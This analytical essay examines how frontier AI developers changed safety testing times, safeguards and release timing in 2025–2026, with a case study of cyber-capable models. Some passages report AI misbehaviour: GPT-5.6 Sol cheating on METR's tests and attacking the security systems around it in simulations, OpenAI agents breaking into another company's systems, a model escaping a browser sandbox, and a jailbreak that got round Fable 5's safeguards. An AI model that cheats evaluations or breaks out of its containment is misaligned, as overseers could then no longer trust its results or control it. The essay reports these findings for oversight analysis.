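In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarized the report on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while people involved in testing o3 said the work was less thorough and had too few resources. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's own safety staff and outside groups.

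OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models, and the company answered that these were nearly identical to the final ones.

Suppose a tester takes three weeks on average to find a hidden dangerous capability. The tester then has a 28% chance of finding it within one week, 63% within three weeks, and almost 100% within six months. Automation could make up the difference, but it would have to make testing 26 times as fast to fit six months' work into a week. That is believable for running thousands of standard questions, but less so for the other work that *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,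 2026) lists: designing tests for the particular model, debugging them and running them again.

The reported cut is also hard to date. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing times and spot-checked the results. The best series covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for developers.

| OpenAI model | Launch | Time METR spent testing |
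|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |

METR had more time to test o3 than it had for either of the models before it. Other testers may well have had only days, so this doesn't refute the Financial Times, but it suggests that most of the drop in testing time from GPT-4's six months had happened by September 2024. Rivals' launches in early 2025 can't explain a drop that early. OpenAI was also releasing models far more often. At its 2026 pace of one launch every 35 days, giving each model six months of testing would mean testing about five at once.

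Learning about safety is a poor explanation for the shorter tests, because OpenAI's stated concern was rising. Three months after the report, OpenAI announced that one of its products might help a novice make a biological weapon. Marginal-risk reasoning doesn't fit either, since the reported reply contains no comparison with a rival. Competitive pressure fits best, though the evidence for that motive comes from anonymous sources, and improved methods, which OpenAI cited, could explain part of the change.

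A similar pattern at Anthropic is better documented. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but three working days for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Giving outside testers less time as this uncertainty grew looks like a response to competitive pressure, although Anthropic's own tests may have taken much longer, and the dates don't tie the change to any particular rival.

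Later in 2026, outsiders got deeper access to OpenAI's models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model's unedited reasoning, a version without guardrails, and information about incidents inside the company. But METR couldn't measure the model's abilities reliably, because the model often cheated. Its estimate of the longest software task the model could complete half the time, measured in human working time, was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo and two other organizations would work on site to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring.

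Competition wouldn't lead to this if it weakened all scrutiny, but it might if it mainly weakened the scrutiny that delays launches. A four-week test before each release would delay a launch, while assessors who work inside the company all year needn't.

### Stronger biological safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and Claude's answers, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a whole model. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but was erring on the side of caution.

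OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and uses a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company would treat the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability. It was the first OpenAI model to receive this classification, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI called the decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave the same reason when it kept the classification for GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind and xAI also announced in August that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog.

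Four companies had become more cautious within about three months. If they were following each other, this was the opposite of a release cascade. Some version of either explanation, learning about safety or competitive pressure, fits this change.

The other developers may have learned from Anthropic's decision that models of this ability could be dangerous, which would raise *p*. The decision may also have changed the marginal-risk calculation. If Ash protects its own model, and the share of harm that would happen anyway falls from 70% to 20%, Cedar's filter prevents 1.2 units of harm instead of 0.45 and is worth the delay. Competition could also push companies to add protections, because a company with a filter that annoys biologists loses fewer customers if rivals' products annoy them too, and no company wants to be the only one without protections after an attack.

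The companies may instead have been responding to the same facts. Their models were reaching expert level in biology at about the same time, and their frameworks called for stronger protections at that level. They were also talking to each other. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published on 30 July by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, drew on discussions among experts within the group and in the wider biosecurity community. European rules on testing the most powerful models were also due to take effect later that year.

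Anthropic's part of the sequence is the easiest to explain. The company published plans for these safeguards in October 2024, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it began putting them in place before any of its models required them. On the day it released Opus 4 with these safeguards, Anthropic also released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, lighter standard. Both models faced the same rivals, but they got different protections because their abilities differed.

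OpenAI's part is less clear. According to the AI Lab Watch post *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT Agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests. Yet OpenAI hadn't treated o3 as "High". If the two models were about equally dangerous, OpenAI's judgement must have changed between April and July, and Anthropic's announcement came in between. However, Transformer reports that the newer model did look riskier on certain tests. The AI Lab Watch post also suggests that companies may never have properly shown their previous models to be safe, in which case OpenAI may have just corrected an old mistake.

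Shared readiness is probably the main explanation, since it accounts for Anthropic's preparations and doesn't require any company to have built its protections in a few weeks. But Anthropic's example could have partly influenced each of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and no public evidence rules that out. The later companies also disclosed less. Anthropic and OpenAI published outlines of their safeguards with some evidence that they worked, while Google revealed almost nothing and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them. Such limited disclosure could come from a company that followed only to protect its reputation, which would need little more than an announcement, or from one that had excellent filters but kept the details secret.

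Anthropic relaxed one requirement as it tightened the rest. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the threats in question didn't call for such protection, partly because few employees could steal a model. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard in time. Recording May 2025 as only "stronger" or "weaker" would omit either the tightening or the relaxation.

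### Better safeguards and more capable models

Suppose a model has a 0.02 chance of causing serious harm without safeguards. Cedar's filter cuts that chance by three quarters, and vetting customers halves what remains, leaving 0.0025. Cedar then builds a better filter that prevents 95% of the harm by itself, and it stops vetting customers. Outsiders see Cedar drop a safeguard soon after Ash's launch, but the launch did not influence Cedar's decision, and the risk has fallen to 0.001.

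It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a stronger filter means a safer product. If Cedar's next model has an unprotected risk of 0.1, the better filter leaves a risk of 0.005, twice the original figure, so the product is more dangerous even though its filter is much stronger.

Safeguards have become stronger while models have become more capable. MLex reports that by December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute needed 40 times as long to get past models' safeguards as it had two years earlier, though it still broke every one it tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how, over much the same period, models overtook PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. A list of safeguards is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of the capabilities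 each one had to restrict.

Changes in safeguards are easiest to interpret when the model stays the same. If a developer loosens the protections on a model that has been on sale for months, the reason can't be that the model has become less capable. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. That would have been learning from its own tests, not from a rival. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve those protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It had not lowered the standard after more than a year of use.

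Tests can also become less informative as models improve. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could still catch bad behaviour. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A developer that relaxed its monitoring after such a result could be mistaking undetected bad behaviour for safety.

### Anthropic's promise to match its competitors

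Since its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's safety policy has contained rules that could make the company deliberately follow a rival in becoming more cautious. These rules are in Appendix A, along with the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead.

Under one rule, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor if it has strong evidence that the competitor's measure reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than its own equivalent does, and if it could do the same at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime.

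The promise to delay until Anthropic's protections match its competitors' is stricter, but it covers only "highly capable" models. It also applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A single careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all four met it would be only 41%.

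Both rules depend on what rivals disclose. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a rule applies. A competitor that protects its model well but explains almost nothing, as Google did with its biological safeguards in 2025, might never give Anthropic the strong evidence it needs. Publishing the details of a good safeguard could therefore have benefits beyond the publisher's own products.

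Anthropic might copy a rival's safeguard under these rules even if its estimate of the danger hasn't changed and it hasn't lost any customers, so outsiders can't conclude from the copying that it has become more worried. A pause wouldn't prove that a rule had applied either, because Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause for other reasons.

### What outsiders can read, and what they can't

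A system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, is the most useful public document for dating a change in safeguards. It usually gives the main test results and the risk category, and sometimes how long outside testers had to test the model. But the developer decides what goes in. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI had the final say over which of outside testers' findings appeared in its system cards. METR published its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol and changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

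A missing test is especially hard to interpret. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. Google didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran the tests or waived them.

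Changelogs record how a company's rules changed and its official reason for the change. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That might be true, but a company under pressure might give the same reason even if it weren't. Changelogs also leave out earlier drafts and the names of people who objected.

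Many companies don't provide even that much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. It found that some commitments had weakened, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes a changelog and its reasons. A July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies that weaken their commitments around the same time could be reacting to each other or to the same political climate.

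Disclosure laws add some information, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Gallagher points out that companies still write the frameworks themselves, and that neither law provides for independent checks on whether they follow them. Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53, which Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. Analysts should read both, because a change to the voluntary policy doesn't necessarily affect what the law enforces.

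The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to let qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model has already proved comparably safe or they can't find suitable testers. Under the code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks, which is longer than METR spent testing any of the OpenAI models above. But signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials may be able to see changes that the public can't.

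Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a public record of relaxed safeguards. The company promises to discuss noteworthy changes in its protections, including temporary ones, and to disclose where it has removed text. But the reports appear every three to six months. At the 2026 pace, Anthropic and its rivals together launch between 11 and 23 flagship models in that time, so it would be hard to link a change to a particular launch unless the report dated the change.

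The largest gap in this evidence concerns models that weren't released. Suppose ten developers have finished models when Ash launches. Four drop a safeguard and release theirs within a month, while six become worried and wait. Every system card published that month would come from a developer that had dropped a safeguard, and an analyst could easily conclude that Ash's launch had made the whole industry less careful. Decisions to hold back do sometimes become public. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports one that OpenAI made in September 2026.

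## A worked case: the cyber-capable models of April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to offer to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). They could then fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

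Over the next five months, Anthropic and OpenAI released a series of models with strong hacking skills, and the US government intervened in both companies' releases.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security specialists |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | The public |
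| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them | No customers |
| 22 June | OpenAI releases the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
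| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6, and the government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again | About 20 approved companies (GPT-5.6) |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | The public (Fable 5) |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | The public |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Selected organizations, then paying customers |

OpenAI may not have been timing these launches in response to Anthropic. By Segreto's count, it launched a flagship about every 35 days in 2026, so even if it was ignoring Anthropic, it had a 37% chance of launching one within 16 days of the Mythos announcement, as it did with GPT-5.5.

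### Similar skills at about the same time

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and found them about equally good at hacking. Its 95 small tests cover skills such as analysing compiled programs and breaking into websites. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the pass rates on the expert-level tests: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. With so few tests, chance could easily explain the gap of less than three points between the top two.

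GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences.

Anthropic's announcement can't have caused OpenAI to improve its pass rate by 19 points in 16 days. According to The Decoder, the institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. Two companies improving their coding models could therefore have reached this level at about the same time without trying to match each other.

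OpenAI's system for restricting access also predated Mythos. On 5 February, OpenAI launched a programme that checked the identity of people doing security work and invited a smaller group to apply for more permissive models. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, some with downloadable weights, and argued that defenders should get the best tools first. On 7 April, Anthropic promised a similar programme for specialists whose legitimate work its safeguards would block, so if either company copied the idea, it was probably Anthropic.

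GPT-5.4-Cyber is a little harder to interpret, because it came out only a week after the Mythos announcement. It was a version of an existing model that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. A week is very little time for that training and testing, so OpenAI had probably started earlier. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents it as preparation for the company's own stronger models and doesn't mention Mythos. OpenAI may still have brought the announcement forward, since some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April and OpenAI could have heard about it. Shared readiness explains why both companies had these models in the spring, but it can't explain the exact dates.

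### What a developer without rivals would do

Both companies gave security specialists early access to some models. This was not necessarily imitation, since *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) derives a limited first release from a theoretical model with only one developer.

The developer chooses how many weeks defenders can use a new AI model while attackers still use the previous one. Attackers must find a flaw and write code to exploit it. Defenders must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results while playing the role of five security experts.

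A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. This table applies that formula to their estimates for a single flaw.

| AI models in use | Attackers' average time to an exploit | Defenders' average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
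| Attackers have Opus 4.6, defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers would have had an exploit about three weeks before defenders had a patch. A head start puts the defenders in front. (The full model also lets attackers work out an exploit by studying a patch after its release.)

With two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces Landolt and colleagues' measure of attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks. A limited first release remained the best policy in 95% of simulations that varied the estimated probabilities, though the simulations varied them only as much as GPT-5.1's five experts disagreed.

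The best length for the head start depends heavily on how much is lost by waiting. In the model, a working exploit does one unit of damage a week if nobody has installed a patch. Landolt and colleagues set the loss from delay at 0.05 units a week, but had no public data to base this on. At that rate, a 24-week head start loses 1.2 units and prevents about 3.5 units of damage. If a rival's launch tripled the weekly loss, the same head start would lose 3.6 units, and the developer would do better with a shorter one or none. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work, but competitive pressure would enter their model by raising the loss from delay.

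Anthropic released a public version nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, sooner than either figure. But that version blocked hacking requests, so the defenders kept much of their advantage. We can't infer Anthropic's or OpenAI's actual reasons from the model. A limited first release makes sense even for a developer with nobody to imitate, so the fact that both developers did it is weak evidence that one copied the other.

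### Signs of hurry

According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had tuned these classifiers conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but caught some harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry.

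As competitive pressure would predict, Anthropic launched with crude, overly strict filters and put off making them accurate, which was the slowest part of the work. It accepted a worse product to avoid a longer delay. Its hurry therefore made the safeguards stricter, at least on launch day, so someone who looked only for weakened safeguards would have missed the hurry.

The launch post doesn't connect this hurry to a rival. Anthropic said it wanted to bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, and compared Fable 5 favourably with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. Companies make such comparisons at almost every launch, so these comparisons reveal little about how Anthropic or OpenAI chose its release dates.

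Competitive pressure is a weaker explanation for the release of GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. But over the previous several weeks, while Fable 5 was on sale, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and its release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer pause in its largest training runs, one of which restarted only on 28 August. Competitive pressure may have shortened these delays but didn't prevent them.

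### What each company had learned about the danger

Anthropic's April announcement was bad news about safety. A developer that learned from it should have become more worried about its own models, so the announcement was unlikely to start a release cascade. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later. It had written on 14 April that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its upcoming, more powerful models. OpenAI hasn't published a risk estimate for GPT-5.5 from before the Mythos announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the news changed its assessment.

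OpenAI also seemed to disapprove of restricted access while using it. In the same 14 April post, OpenAI wrote that it wasn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's approach. But it also restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber there, and to GPT-5.5-Cyber three weeks later.

However, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of how capable it was, whereas OpenAI restricted its cyber versions because they refused less. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 declines to test an exploit on a live website, even for a vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber does it. OpenAI added that the May preview wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The company could therefore have still believed that powerful models should be widely available while keeping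 the versions with fewer protections for people it had vetted.

OpenAI's policy changed more clearly with Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The change followed new evidence, but that evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

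OpenAI had also learned from its own accident, which it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems while taking a hacking test. It later built a simulation in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

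Semafor writes that Astra's phased release "echoes" that of Mythos. By then, OpenAI had had almost five months to see how Anthropic's approach worked, so it may have learned something from it, though the lesson would have been to be more careful.

Anthropic's June launch is a better candidate for a release cascade. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. In between, OpenAI had offered a comparable model to the public for 47 days. Under the invented figures used earlier, in which a dangerous model has a 40% chance of causing a visible incident within three months, 47 days without one would be modest evidence of safety, raising an observer's probability that the model is safe from 0.50 to about 0.57.

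Anthropic's launch post attributes the release to improvements in the company's own safeguards, not to GPT-5.5's record. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting a model to help with a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. A launch post is weak evidence of a company's reasons, but Anthropic's actions fit this account. If GPT-5.5's record had persuaded the company that such models were fairly harmless, it would have had less reason to strengthen its protections. Instead, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch and kept Mythos 5 restricted. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, knowing this would lose it some goodwill.

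### How Anthropic defended Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities.

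Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It later tested this, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

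This is marginal-risk reasoning, and it is fairly convincing for the flaws in Amazon's report, because *s* in the release rule is close to 1 for those flaws. But the same reasoning can't justify releasing all of the model's capabilities, since Anthropic also claimed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that claim is true, *s* was much lower for the model's most dangerous skills.

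Anthropic also made this argument after the launch, when it was trying to get its product back on sale, so it is poor evidence of why the company released Fable 5. If Anthropic had been relying on rivals' models to excuse its own, it could have made the case as soon as GPT-5.5 came out. Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI's model was generally available. Anthropic instead spent another seven weeks on stronger safeguards.

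There was also a good reason not to treat GPT-5.5 as a full substitute. Ordinary users couldn't easily access all the abilities the institute had measured. In another of OpenAI's examples, the default GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published vulnerability, while the version for vetted defenders wrote one.

Marginal-risk reasoning may matter more in future. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for jailbreak severity. One of its four proposed criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with widely available tools, including weaker AI models. The same jailbreak would therefore score lower on this criterion after a rival released a capable model, even if the jailbroken model hadn't changed.

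### The government as a common shock

The June order named only Anthropic's models, and a US official confirmed it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. After a separate government request, OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 and on 26 June limited it to about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the request came from two White House offices, which worried that hostile actors would get the technology before US agencies had identified the threats.

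The common shock was therefore the government's wider concern about hacking, which led to the order against Anthropic, among other things. President Trump had already signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, including at White House meetings in early June. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve customers one by one. Its plans for GPT-5.6 were well under way before Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

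The shock moved both companies' release dates. On 26 June, four days before the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, OpenAI announced that it planned to release GPT-5.6 broadly in the coming weeks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public eight days later. Without the earlier announcement, those two dates would make GPT-5.6 look like a quick reply to a rival. OpenAI accepted the restricted preview because it considered this the strongest route to a wider release, but it objected to such a process becoming permanent.

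Officials' demands probably explain much of the timing in late June and early July, but they can't explain why OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April or why Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for delaying Astra.

### OpenAI's release while Fable 5 was unavailable

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also resembles the failed drug trials that Krieger used to separate learning from competition. If OpenAI took the withdrawal as a warning about models of this kind, we would expect it to hold back its own, but if it was mainly worried about competition, it had a chance to win Anthropic's customers by releasing quickly.

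On 22 June, ten days after the withdrawal, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that OpenAI had expanded its partnerships in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. Foreign governments' access to Mythos had been a major topic at the G7 summit the week before. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a heated race to supply defenders. OpenAI appears to have been filling the gap left by the withdrawal.

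But OpenAI had been preparing this release for some time. It had previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May and said it expected to offer more cyber-capable models. The release was part of a programme called Daybreak, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) dates to May. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced more than two dozen security partners and a project to repair open-source software. More than 30 software projects had joined the repair project, which had already run a five-day trial. Arranging all of that in ten days would have been hard. OpenAI could still have moved the date forward, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it did.

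OpenAI had discussed the day's announcements with US government officials beforehand, and Sam Altman mentioned working with the government in his launch post, quoted by TestingCatalog. If officials had told OpenAI that they were comfortable with the release, OpenAI had less reason to treat Anthropic's trouble as a warning. Axios found it unclear why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic couldn't, and noted reports that personality clashes had contributed to the order against Anthropic.

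Those reports also weaken the test of learning, because a developer that was carefully learning about safety could reasonably have changed nothing after the order against Anthropic. Rivals learn something about biology from a failed drug trial, but they may have learned more from this order about Anthropic's relationship with the White House than about safety. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic argued publicly that the flaws at issue were minor.

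GPT-5.5-Cyber was not a replacement for Fable 5 either, because OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders. It competed with Mythos 5 for a small group of specialists. A company that wanted Fable 5's ordinary customers would have hurried to release a general-purpose model. OpenAI had one nearly ready, GPT-5.6, but the government delayed its public release until after Fable 5 had returned. The delay prevented a launch during Fable 5's absence, which would have been the best test of competitive pressure.

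### How strong the evidence is for each explanation

In this table, "strong" means dated records or independent tests support the explanation and are hard to explain under the alternatives. "Moderate" means the evidence fits the explanation better than most alternatives. "Weak" means the evidence fits several explanations about equally well or counts against the one given.

| Explanation | Best evidence for it | Main problem | Grade |
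|---|---|---|---|
| Shared readiness | GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and OpenAI's vetted-access programme was two months older than the Mythos announcement | It can't explain the exact launch dates | Strong for why the models existed, weak for the dates |
| Common shock | The government disrupted both companies' releases in June | It can't explain the April and May launches, or Astra | Strong for late June and early July, weak otherwise |
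| Competitive pressure | Anthropic accepted overly strict filters so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner | No public record links the hurry to a rival, and OpenAI delayed Astra | Moderate for Fable 5, weak for the other launches |
| Marginal-risk reasoning | Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws | Anthropic made the argument after the launch, about minor flaws | Weak as a cause of any launch |
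| Learning about safety from a rival | Anthropic could observe GPT-5.5 for 47 days before launching Fable 5 | Both companies credited their own tests and safeguards | Weak |
| Release cascade | Anthropic went from a restricted model to a public one after OpenAI's public launch | No known record shows either company overruling its own warning because a rival had launched | Very weak |
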